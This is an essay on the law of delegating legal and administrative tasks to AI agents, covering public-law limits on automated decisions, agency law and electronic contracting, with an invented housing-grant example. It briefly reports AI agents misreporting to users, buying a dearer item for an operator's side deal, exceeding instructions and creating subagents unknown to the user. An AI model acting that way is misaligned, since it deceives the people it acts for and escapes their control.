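# Delegating legal and administrative tasks to AI agents: how rules are represented, interpreted and enforced

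## What it means to hand legal tasks to an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. A system that finds the form for a housing benefit, fills it in, attaches the payslips and sends it off is an agent, while a chatbot that only explains how to apply is not. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which the system takes a fairly general instruction, works out a plan and carries it out using tools that act outside the system, for instance by sending an email, executing a contract or running code that operates a machine. At the core of most current agents is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word.

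An agent's principal is the person, firm or public body it acts for. Delegation means giving someone or something else the power to act or decide in one's place, within stated limits. Solicitors, estate agents and company directors all act for principals, and courts have long experience of judging whether they kept to their instructions. These people can read a rule, explain themselves and suffer a penalty. An AI agent can process the rule and produce text that looks like an explanation, but it has no savings or liberty to lose. Legal systems also do not yet treat it as a subject of the law, as Hadfield points out, so somebody else has to answer for what it does.

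In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) compare the difficulty of setting the "stated limits" to a problem economists know from contracts. Just as nobody can write a contract that covers every eventuality, nobody can spell out in advance every choice they would want an agent to make. "Find me a flat I can afford near work", for example, leaves open whether a two-year lease or a damp ground floor is acceptable. Hadfield and Koh treat how the agent fills such gaps, and when it should stop and ask, as matters of design. They add that the developer who trained the model faced the same difficulty. The goals set in training are also incomplete, so nobody can be sure exactly what the finished system is pursuing.

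These limits are loosening in payment services. In mid-2025 OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, still needed its user to type in a name and card details for every purchase, according to Hadfield. *Giving agents the ability to pay*, from the payment company Stripe, describes a newer arrangement, in which the agent prepares the purchase, the person approves it on a phone, and the agent receives a one-time card. Stripe plans to let people set spending limits and choose when the agent may go ahead without asking. Only this planned arrangement fully meets the definition above. Having a person approve each purchase meets it partway, and much of what companies currently sell as "agents" works like this.

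### Two roles, and how much agents already do

An agent in an administrative role makes decisions for a public body, such as whether to pay a grant, issue a permit or impose a fine. The person affected did not choose the agent and usually cannot go to another body instead. The public body needs a legal power to make these decisions, and public law determines whether it may delegate that power to software.

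An AI agent in an economic role buys, signs contracts or makes claims for a person or firm. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed testing whether an advanced agent of this kind could turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. To pass, Hadfield explains, the agent would have to sign supply contracts, arrange warehousing and insurance, hire people for some tasks, set prices, and look up the product regulations, which it might or might not follow. Hadfield then asks who is party to those contracts and who is liable if the agent breaks the regulations. Answering "the user" doesn't help a supplier who cannot find out who the user is.

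An agent's economic role also includes bargaining. Hadfield and Koh recall an old result about negotiation, that a principal often does better by sending someone less desperate for a deal than the principal is. Human negotiators offer a limited choice of temperaments, but a principal could, at least in theory, set how stubborn a software agent is. Hadfield and Koh warn that if both sides do this, deals that would have benefited everyone may fall through.

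How much of this already happens depends on what one counts. Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of more than a fifth of the web, reported in July 2026 that over half of internet traffic is now non-human. That figure covers bots in general, including the crawlers that copy pages to train models, so *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) overstates it by presenting it as a threshold that "agent traffic" has crossed. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which also draws on Cloudflare's data but uses a broader count, puts bots at 35.49% of all web requests in the third quarter of 2026.

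Agents that carry out tasks in a browser made up about 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in 2025, according to figures from the firm HUMAN Security summarised in *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*. Fortune (2026) reported from the same firm's data that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms had grown by 7,851% in a year, or roughly eightyfold. The 2025 share is therefore probably out of date.

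AI agents visit websites and fill in forms in very large numbers, but they still appear to spend people's money only rarely, at least in retail. According to Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. That is about one two-thousandth of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that the company processed in the same period a year earlier. A Stripe economist described the technology as three months old.

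### Commands, legal effects and standards

A norm, as the term is used here, is a rule that obliges, permits or forbids an act, or that gives an act its legal effect. "No parking" forbids an act, and a driver who parks there has broken the rule. The rule that a signature makes a contract gives signing its legal effect but doesn't require anyone to sign, so a person who forgets to sign a lease has committed no offence but has no lease. Lawyers often call rules of this second kind constitutive, because they bring something into being, such as a contract, a marriage or a company.

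When an AI agent breaks a command, somebody can detect and punish the breach, but when it gets a constitutive rule wrong, its act usually has no legal effect and everyone behaves as though it did. An agent might file a claim in a form that the agency cannot accept, report success, and leave its principal waiting for a payment that nobody owes. A design that only stops agents from doing forbidden things would not catch this failure.

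Norms also differ in how much they settle in advance. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a precise rule. "Drive with due care" is a standard, which leaves whoever applies it to decide what counts as due care. Precise rules are easy to apply and their outcomes are easy to predict, but they give silly results in cases the drafter never imagined. Standards handle such cases better, though their outcomes are harder to predict. Legislation often mixes the two within one sentence, which makes it hard to assign precise rules to machines and standards to people. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that even humans struggle to interpret rules in ordinary language consistently on fairly routine tasks, and suggests that this may be harder still for current AI agents.

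### An invented example: the housing grant

Later sections return to the following invented case. A tenant with a monthly income under 2,000 is entitled to a housing grant of 300, unless the tenant gave up income without good reason. The agency that runs the scheme may waive any condition in cases of hardship. The tenant's AI agent rents the flat and files the claim, and the agency's AI agent decides it.

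This short scheme contains most of the difficulties. "Under 2,000" is a precise rule. Once someone has settled what counts as income, 1,999 qualifies and 2,000 does not. "Without good reason" is a standard. A tenant who cut their working hours to nurse a sick parent probably had a good reason, and one who was bored probably did not, but many cases fall in between. "Hardship" is also a standard, and because the scheme says "may", the agency has a choice even after it finds hardship.

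The agency may waive *any* condition, including the 2,000 threshold, so a tenant on 2,100 can lawfully receive the grant. A program that refuses everyone at or above 2,000 therefore gets the law wrong, even though the threshold was the one part of the scheme that looked safe to automate.

In this case, the tenant's agent acts in an economic role towards both the landlord and the state, and the agency's agent acts in an administrative one. The two agents could run on the same underlying model even if different companies sold them. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that every agent built on a base model inherits its legal reasoning and values, so agents that look independent may behave in highly correlated ways. If the model interprets "good reason" oddly, the tenant's agent may overlook an argument that the agency's agent would also have missed.

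### The stages of a delegated act

A delegated act passes through seven stages. In the housing case they look like this:

1. Authority. The tenant tells the agent what it may do, say, sign a lease up to a certain rent and claim the grant. On the other side, the agency needs a legal basis for letting software decide.
2. Encoded rule. Someone puts the grant scheme into a form that the agency's agent can use, whether program code, written instructions to a language model, or a combination.
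3. Interpretation. The agent applies the words to the facts. Was nursing a parent a good reason to give up income?
4. Check. Just before the decision takes effect, software or an official tests it against a set of rules. A payment of 3,000 instead of 300 ought to stop here.
5. Act. The tenant's agent signs the lease, or the agency's agent issues the decision, and somebody's legal position changes.
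6. Attribution. Suppose the claim misstated the tenant's income. Someone now has to establish who is legally answerable: the tenant, the company that supplied the agent, or possibly the agency that misread the form. Registration of agents is one proposal for making this easier.
7. Appeal. The tenant contests a refusal, and somebody with the power to change it looks at the case again.

Real cases don't always follow this order. An agent may read the statute directly, with no separate encoding, and many online purchases go through without any meaningful check. The order is still useful because it shows how an error in one step can carry through the later ones. If the person who encoded the scheme left out the hardship waiver, the agent will interpret the remaining rule correctly, and the check will pass because it tests against the same incomplete rule. The refusal will look sound, and the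 mistake will come to light only if the tenant appeals.

Every stage depends on legal infrastructure, meaning the registries, procedures, standards and institutions through which people make, apply and enforce legal rules. A land register is legal infrastructure, and so is the address at which a claimant can serve papers on a company. Hadfield argues that AI policy has mostly concerned which conduct to allow or restrict, and has neglected the infrastructure needed to make any such rule work. Some technical infrastructure for agents exists. The Model Context Protocol standardises how agents connect to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol standardises how they communicate with each other, but neither determines who is liable. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe the protocols and standards now in development as early-stage, and conclude that the means to identify, track and control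 today's agents are still missing.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) goes further, arguing that the law must take a form to which agents can conform and must be applied at the time of each act and at the speed of the agents, whereas courts respond slowly, after the event, and at a distance from the systems that produced the conduct. Enforcement this strict has never been achieved with people. Most speeding drivers are never stopped by the police, and societies tolerate that. The case for a stricter regime rests on volume, because an agent that misreads the grant scheme can repeat the mistake in thousands of claims before a tribunal has heard the first. The case is much weaker where an agent acts rarely or its acts are easy to undo.

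### Software as a regulator

Software can also regulate conduct with no legal rule behind it. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, an essay better known as "Code Is Law", Lessig (2000) argued that the internet's software and hardware set the terms on which people live there, much as legislation does elsewhere. For example, a system that checks age could let visitors prove that they are adults and reveal nothing else, or it could also disclose their name, address and citizenship. Both designs enforce the same age limit, but only the first protects privacy, and the system's designer chooses between them. In *Cyberspace's Constitution* (2000), a draft lecture, Lessig places this "architecture" beside three other regulators, which are laws, markets and norms (meaning social expectations). Lessig's political point was that people write the code, so if government stays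 out, private designers make these choices alone.

In the housing case, suppose the online claim form rejects any income of 2,000 or more before the claimant can press "submit". The hardship waiver is still law, but claimants with that income can no longer ask for it. Private software can restrict tenants in a similar way. Cloudflare (2026) announced that from 15 September 2026 its default setting for new websites would block agents acting on a person's behalf from pages that carry advertisements, while still admitting search crawlers. Site owners can change the setting, but if they don't, the company's default may stop a tenant's agent from reading a page of flat listings that the tenant can read in person, even though no law forbids the agent from doing so.

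Lessig had in mind ordinary programs, which do the same thing every time. *Algorithmic Authority and the Clinical Standard of Care* (2026), a paper on medical AI, objects that machine-learning systems do not fit his model, since their outputs can vary between runs even on identical inputs. The claim form will reject an income of 2,000 every time, but an agent built on a language model might find hardship in one claim and miss it in another with the same facts. Lessig's premise that people write the code also needs adjusting. As Hadfield explains, programmers write the learning procedure, and a computer then works out the model's operations by trial and error, in a form that humans cannot currently read. A tenant who wants to know why the agency's agent rejected a "good reason" may find that no programmer wrote a rule about it.

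## When a public body may let an AI agent decide

The housing agency's AI agent can refuse a tenant only if the agency has the power to let software make that decision. A private landlord may hand its decisions to anyone or anything unless a law forbids it, but a public body has only the powers the law gives it. Legislation usually gives a power to a particular office, such as a minister, a commissioner or "an officer". Courts in Britain, Australia and other common-law countries therefore check that the statute allows this way of deciding and that the office-holder has not passed the power on without permission. If the power includes discretion, meaning a lawful choice between outcomes, they also check that somebody exercised it in the individual case and that the body did not fix the answer in advance.

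### Authority, delegation and discretion

The wording of a statute can be enough to invalidate an automated decision. In *Khan Properties* (2017), a British tax tribunal cancelled a penalty because the legislation let "an officer" impose it, and a computer had imposed it with no officer involved. Parliament responded with the Finance Act 2020, which lets the tax authority use a computer for anything an officer could do and also covers past decisions.

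The rule against delegating a power protects the legislature's choice of decision-maker, but it has a large exception in Britain. In *Carltona* (1943) the Court of Appeal accepted that a civil servant could requisition a factory in a minister's name, since no minister could personally make the thousands of decisions that statutes assign to ministers. The court treated the civil servant's act as the minister's own, partly because the minister answers to Parliament for the choice of official. It is doubtful that this reasoning extends to software, because a minister can answer for buying an AI agent, but the agent is not an official of suitable rank and experience.

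An office-holder can also give up a power without formally delegating it. In *Lavender* (1970), an English court quashed a planning refusal because the housing minister had adopted a policy of refusing whenever the agriculture minister objected, which in effect left the decision to the agriculture minister. A housing officer who always follows the recommendation of a vendor's AI agent is in much the same position.

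*British Oxygen* (1970) is the leading English case on discretion, and it closely resembles the housing grant. A ministry could pay grants towards industrial equipment but had decided never to pay for items costing less than £25. It refused a grant to British Oxygen, which had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, holding that a body that handles many applications may adopt a policy, even a precise one, as long as it is willing to listen to an applicant with something new to say. The online form that rejects every income of 2,000 or more fails this test because it gives the tenant no chance to make a case.

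An agent built on a language model is harder to classify. It can respond to a letter about a sick parent, so the usual complaint about rigid software does not apply. However, if one model handles every claim, patterns in its decisions may work like a policy that no official adopted and that claimants cannot read. In the case law on discretion, courts assume that a policy has an author who could make an exception, and the cases give little guidance when there isn't one.

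### Pintarich and the mental process

A more basic question is whether software's output counts as a decision. The Full Federal Court of Australia considered this in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Pintarich owed a large tax debt, part of it interest. In December 2014 the tax office sent him a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which it described as including interest. He paid on time, but the tax office later demanded more interest and said it had never agreed to waive any. An officer had typed details into a template for bulk letters, and the computer had generated wording the officer did not intend.

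Two of the three judges, Moshinsky and Derrington, sided with the tax office. They adopted a definition from an earlier immigration case, under which a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but the officer had never considered whether to waive the interest, so the tax office had made no decision that could bind it.

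Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" because agencies now produce many decisions with little or no human thought. Kerr also thought the result was unfair. An agency that sends out something that looks in every way like a decision should not be able to disown it later because of what an official was or wasn't thinking, which the taxpayer had no way of knowing. The High Court refused permission for a further appeal, so the majority's view stands.

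How far the ruling reaches is debatable. The case concerned a mistaken letter from a tax office that had not set out to let a computer decide. The majority's test has odd results if applied literally to a system that does decide. The housing agency's agent could approve a grant, and the agency could withdraw it months later on the ground that nobody had thought about it. A refused tenant might have no "decision" to challenge under the main Australian statute on judicial review, which covers decisions and conduct leading up to them. Kerr's approach avoids both results, but if whatever the machine sends out binds the agency, the agency is also bound by the machine's mistakes, including those that benefit the applicant.

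### Statutes that make the computer's output official

Legislatures can avoid this puzzle with a deeming clause, a provision that treats one thing as another for legal purposes. Section 2 of Britain's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make a benefit decision if an officer is responsible for its operation. Australia's social security legislation lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats their decisions as the department head's own. The Migration Act does the same for the minister, who may also replace the program's decision with one more favourable to the applicant.

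These clauses settle who made the decision, which resolves the problem raised in *Pintarich* wherever they apply, but they do not make the decision lawful. If the department head would have acted unlawfully by refusing every claimant above a threshold without considering a waiver, the same refusal by a computer is just as unlawful and is treated as the department head's own. Both countries wrote these clauses with conventional programs in mind. An officer can be "responsible" for the operation of a benefits calculator in the sense of knowing what it will do with a given input, but nobody can be responsible for a language model in quite that sense. A court may have to decide whether running the system and answering for it is enough.

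Germany set a narrower rule in section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017. An authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". Discretion means a choice about the outcome, usually indicated by the word "may". A margin of assessment, which is rarer, exists where the courts leave the application of a vague term to the authority, as they traditionally do with the marking of examinations. The rule for social benefits, in section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code, is looser. It allows full automation unless something in the individual case calls for an official.

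### Article 22 and the official who signs

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A benefits agency will normally need the last exception, so it still needs a statute that authorises its automated decisions.

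Because of the word "solely", a public body could try to avoid the rule by having a person sign the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU made this harder in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. A lender had rejected a loan applicant scored by SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation of the score, because the lender would be unable to give one and the credit agency would have no duty to. The same reasoning would apply to a housing officer who nearly always follows an AI agent's hardship rating.

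In November 2025 the European Commission's Digital Omnibus package proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of the cases in which automated decisions are allowed. The main change would let companies rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. This would make little difference to a public body, which would still need a law that permits it to automate the decision.

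Britain has replaced its version of Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, people subject to significant, solely automated decisions have had rights to information, to make representations, to obtain human intervention and to contest the result (Huq, 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*). These rights do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. A tenant refused by software alone therefore has more specific protection than one refused by an official who followed the software's recommendation.

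Huq looks for the missing protection in the *Tameside* duty, named after a 1976 House of Lords case. It requires a decision-maker to take reasonable steps to gather the information needed to answer the right question. An official who signs a recommendation without finding out what it omitted may breach that duty. The duty is a useful fallback, but the tenant has to go to court to enforce it.

European administrative law assumes that officials decide, according to the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Ardeleanu on Algorithmic Administrative Authority* (2026). Anca-Monica Ardeleanu of the University of Bucharest finds this assumption increasingly hard to sustain, but an algorithm cannot hold the authority either because it has no legal standing. The result is a hybrid in which nobody fits the old description of the decision-maker. This is a fair description of practice but a risky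 basis for legal rules, because an agency would have an incentive to share its responsibility with something that no one can sue.

### Private delegation and rulemaking in the United States

American courts pay particular attention to delegations of public power to private parties. In *Carter Coal* (1936) the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let a majority of coal producers and miners set terms for the rest of the industry. Four years later it accepted a scheme in which private boards proposed coal prices and a government commission approved them, so a private party may help an agency as long as the agency makes the final decision.

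A public body can keep the final say without having to do much. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy fund for which a private company calculates the financial projections. The Federal Communications Commission may revise those figures, but they take effect if it does nothing for fourteen days. An agency that wanted an AI vendor's system to prepare its decisions could cite this case. The analogy is imperfect because an agency can check a cost projection against the accounts, but not a judgment that a tenant lacked a good reason.

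US agencies currently use AI more to help write rules than to openly decide individual cases. According to Bloomberg reporting extracted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each public comment supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule, and the Department of Transportation uses agentic AI to sort comments and detect their sentiment. Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn the resulting rules. The Administrative Procedure Act requires reasoned decision-making, and one computer scientist told Bloomberg that it is generally impossible to understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports similar concerns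 that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

A missed argument is probably a greater danger here than the model's opacity. American courts review the reasons an agency gives and the record behind them, and they have long refused to probe an official's thinking, which is nearly the reverse of the approach in *Pintarich*. But agencies must respond to significant comments, and public comment is not a vote. If a tool correctly counts 9,000 opponents but files the one serious technical objection under "negative", the agency may leave it unanswered and expose the rule to challenge.

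### Government programmes in 2026

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious programme. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a plan to move half of government sectors and services to agentic AI within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government will assess ministers and directors general on how quickly they adopt agentic AI, according to the Cabinet's statement, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, published by Dubai Media Office.

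In May the Cabinet approved a first list of services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, along with training for 80,000 employees, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Each ministry's team sets its own targets and indicators, so what counts as half is open to dispute. Middle East AI News reports that the first four agents appeared in May and that in June 50 federal bodies began 90-day efforts to build their own.

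The legal authority came afterwards. *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* (Al Amir, 2026) describes a federal decree-law, reported on 8 December, that lets federal bodies use AI in their functions and decisions without an amendment to each statute. The law provides that using AI is not a delegation of powers, which removes the delegation problem by definition. It also bars AI systems from exercising discretion, though they may analyse and recommend. The general permission is broader than Britain's or Australia's, while the limit on discretion is close to Germany's.

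This is much more cautious than the announcement in April. The two are consistent only if about half of federal work involves no discretion, which is plausible for licence renewals but much less so for enforcement. Reports also differ on supervision. The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) says AI-generated decisions need human review, while Al Amir describes oversight in proportion to the risk and the system's autonomy. Proportionate oversight could mean an official sees only a sample of low-risk decisions. The Cabinet still has to issue the detailed regulations.

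Officials elsewhere are less sure how to proceed. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich states, has brought together officials from several countries in its Working Group on Agentic AI in Government. In *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), the group's members expect agents to be valuable to public services, but agree that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep the systems safe and trustworthy. They are still working out what governing with agents should look like.

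Staff shortages may lead public bodies to let AI agents decide sooner. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources. The conditions he attached were minimal privileges for each agent, a strong risk-management framework, analysis of the networks and continuous monitoring (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop.

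Rojas's conditions are sensible computer security. They would stop an agent from reaching a database it should not use, but would not give it authority to refuse a farmer a payment. A shortage of staff does not relax any of the legal tests either. If a statute requires an official to exercise discretion and the agency has no officials to spare, the lawful options are to hire some or to change the statute.

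### Australia's framework and the Chaney bill

Australia is considering general rules to sit above its scattered deeming clauses. This follows Robodebt, an unlawful scheme that used automated income averaging to raise debts against welfare recipients. In July 2026 the federal government moved to regulate automated decision-making across its agencies, with the Attorney-General leading, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the planned framework is also among the country's AI safety considerations.

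Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September 2026, and it was still before parliament at the last recorded stage. According to a machine-written summary on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would require federal agencies to assess risks, explain automated decisions to the people affected and keep a human accountable, with tighter controls on high-risk uses. It would also prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, subject to exceptions.

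The bill would govern how an agency used its authority to automate decisions, but that authority would still have to come from a deeming clause or similar provision in another statute. This would address the main weakness of deeming clauses, which establish who is treated as having made a decision but impose almost no conditions on the agency. Private members' bills seldom pass in Australia, so the bill's ideas are more likely to become law through the government's framework, if at all.

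### Which parts of the housing grant an agent may decide

If a statute permits automation, an agent could lawfully find, under any of these systems, that a tenant earns 1,900 and meets the income threshold. Approving that tenant is also safe if nobody disputes why the tenant's income is low, because the scheme then entitles the tenant to the money and leaves the agency no discretion.

"Without good reason" is a more awkward test, because automating it may be lawful but still risky. The phrase is vague, but it gives the agency no discretion, since the tenant either had a good reason or did not, and a court can usually replace the agency's answer with its own. A German lawyer would probably conclude that it leaves the agency no margin of assessment, so section 35a would not bar automation if it governed the grant. Yet an AI agent could easily misjudge whether the tenant's reason was good. A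 legislature that bans only automated discretion will therefore leave many hard judgements open to software.

The hardship waiver is the hardest case because the agency "may" grant it but does not have to. That discretion puts the waiver outside section 35a and the UAE decree-law, and presumably within the general prohibition in Chaney's bill. A British or Australian deeming clause might let software issue the decision, but the agency would still have to be willing to consider unusual cases, as in *British Oxygen*.

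The waiver also applies to the income threshold, so even refusing a claim at an income of 2,100 can involve discretion. If the claim mentions a disabled child or an eviction notice, the agency must consider a waiver before it refuses.

One workable division is to let the agent approve clear claims and send every proposed refusal to an official with the power to waive. The agency would save less money, since refusals and borderline cases take up most of an official's time. The official would also need the tenant's own account and enough time to read it. If the official had only a label reading "no hardship" and a button to confirm, the problem in SCHUFA would recur.

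The legislature could instead replace the waiver with a list of exceptions, for instance by raising the threshold to 2,300 for tenants with a disabled child. An agent could then apply every part of the scheme, and the outcomes would be more predictable. But a tenant on 2,100 whose misfortune was not on the list would get nothing, and no official would have the power to help.

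## When an AI agent's acts bind the person it acts for

The tenant, unlike the housing agency, does not need a statute to let an AI agent act. If the agent signs a lease, agency law and a few short statutes on electronic contracts determine whether the tenant owes the rent. Courts developed agency law over centuries for human intermediaries, and most of the statutes predate language models.

### How a human agent binds a principal

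In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. The agent's promises bind the principal if the agent had authority to make them.

An agent has actual authority to do what the principal told it to do and whatever it reasonably understands the instruction to include. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an assistant who must get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning and pays FedEx $150, although the postal service would have charged $75. The assistant probably had implied authority to spend the money, because nobody had mentioned a budget and FedEx is an ordinary choice. A stated budget changes the result. In a similar example from *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), an agent with a limit of $100 spends $150 and has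 to cover the extra $50.

Apparent authority protects the outsider who deals with the agent. It exists when the outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority and the belief comes from something the principal said or did. A shop that puts someone behind the till must honour the sales that person makes, even at a discount it had privately told them not to give. The agent's own assurance isn't enough, because any fraudster could give one.

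A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. A tenant who learns that an agent signed a lease without permission, then collects the keys and pays the rent, has ratified it. The tenant must know the important facts and accept the whole deal, so they cannot keep the flat and reject the rent.

If the agent had no authority and the principal did not ratify the act, the principal owes nothing, but the outsider can usually sue the agent for wrongly claiming to have authority. Desai and Riedl explain that an agent who conceals the principal's identity also becomes a party to the contract, because the outsider could not judge whether the principal could pay.

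The agent also owes the principal duties of loyalty and disclosure. Loyalty means acting for the principal's benefit and taking no secret profit, and disclosure means passing on facts the principal would want to know. Riedl and Desai describe a shopping agent whose user wants an item for under $500. The agent finds the item at $425 and at $450, and buys the $450 one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The purchase would not break the rules on authority, since the price was within the limit, and the user may never learn of the cheaper offer.

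### Why software is not an agent in this sense

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law from 2006, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. On this view, a program can be neither a principal nor an agent. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) calls this the apparent consensus. Desai and Riedl agree, because an agency relationship requires both sides to consent and software cannot consent. The penalties that agency law relies on also do not deter software.

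Some scholars disagree. Kolt points out that the Restatement qualifies its position with the words "at present" and cites only one article in support. Samir Chopra and Laurence White have suggested a spectrum, on which the case for applying agency law grows with the software's autonomy. Simon Chesterman's objection is hard to answer. Principals are not liable for what agents do beyond their actual or apparent authority, so if software counted as an agent, its user could escape liability when it did something unexpected. The other party would then have a claim only against the program, which owns nothing.

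Kolt therefore uses agency law to identify problems that designers and regulators need to solve, and does not examine how courts should apply it to software. One such problem is the use of subagents. A human agent can normally appoint a subagent only if the principal has indicated consent, or in an emergency when the principal can't be reached. AutoGPT, an early AI agent, could create subagents to help with its tasks. If the tenant's agent brings in another company's agent to negotiate, it may share the tenant's payslips and the most rent the tenant will pay, and the tenant may not know that the other agent exists.

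Kolt doubts that people can monitor agents that act very fast and in unintuitive ways. Desai and Riedl are more optimistic, arguing that designers can make software report to its user with "little room to disobey", and that no purchase goes through unless the seller's system cooperates. They are probably right that software can keep a record for its user, since a log could show both offers in the shopping example. But the user would have to read the log, and Kolt cites evidence that models sometimes deceive people when reporting in their own words. The argument about sellers works best for large online shops, whose systems accept only certain requests. It is weaker for a private landlord who negotiates by email and has no such system.

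### Rules written for machines

The main American statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human saw the terms or knew what the agents were doing. An electronic agent and a person can also form one. New York has its own statute, and the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects contracts made by electronic agents, provided the agent's act is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

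UETA's official commentary describes an electronic agent, despite the name, as a tool and makes the person who uses it responsible for the results. The drafters also foresaw that programs might act autonomously, "and not just automatically", and left courts to adapt if that happened.

Section 14 prevents a party from escaping a contract just because no human agreed to it, but it has no rule for a program that does what its user had forbidden. The closest rule is section 10, which lets a person undo a mistake made while dealing with someone else's program, if the program gave no chance to correct it and the person acts promptly. This might help a landlord who types 110 instead of 1,100 into a form run by the tenant's agent, but it would not help a tenant whose own agent makes a mistake.

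The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed this gap in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. The parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing a system's acts. Without one, an act is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform it. The other party may not rely on an act that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. However, a model law is only a template for national legislation, and there is little sign so far that countries are enacting this one.

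The exception may also turn out to be narrow. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that in negligence cases, unpredictable conduct is part of the foreseeable risk because incidents of agents exceeding their instructions are well known. If courts applied the same reasoning to contracts, they would hardly ever find that a user could not have expected an AI agent's act.

### Whose knowledge counts

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide what a trader "knew" when its program made the trades. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, where a fault in April 2017 cut off the market data that prices depended on. B2C2's trading program fell back on a preset price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate, and other customers' accounts automatically bought at that price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

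Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake about the price and that B2C2 must have known it. The majority held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from writing the program up to the trades. B2C2's programmer had chosen the price as a safeguard for when data ran short, and had not set out to exploit anyone's mistake, so the contracts stood. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the error obvious.

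The majority's test suits the conventional programs both sides used, but it is hard to apply to a language model, because no programmer chose the price. Mance's test still works for a language model, though it makes deals less certain, since a judge may later decide that the price should have looked wrong.

### Companies that blame the software

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a customer that people could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. This contradicted another page on the site, and the airline refused the discount. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages.

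The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, meaning careless false information on which someone reasonably relies. It did not hold that the chatbot had authority to change the airline's fares, so the case is weaker support for agents binding firms than commentators often suggest. The simpler principle that a firm is responsible for what its software tells customers is likely to last. Connecticut now has a similar rule for employment. Employers there have been unable to use AI as a defence to discrimination claims since 1 October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

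In *Mobley v Workday*, job applicants are using agency law to sue Workday, a software company whose screening tools employers use. They allege that the tools disadvantaged people because of race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The agent here is the company, which is a legal person, so the ruling is consistent with the Restatement.

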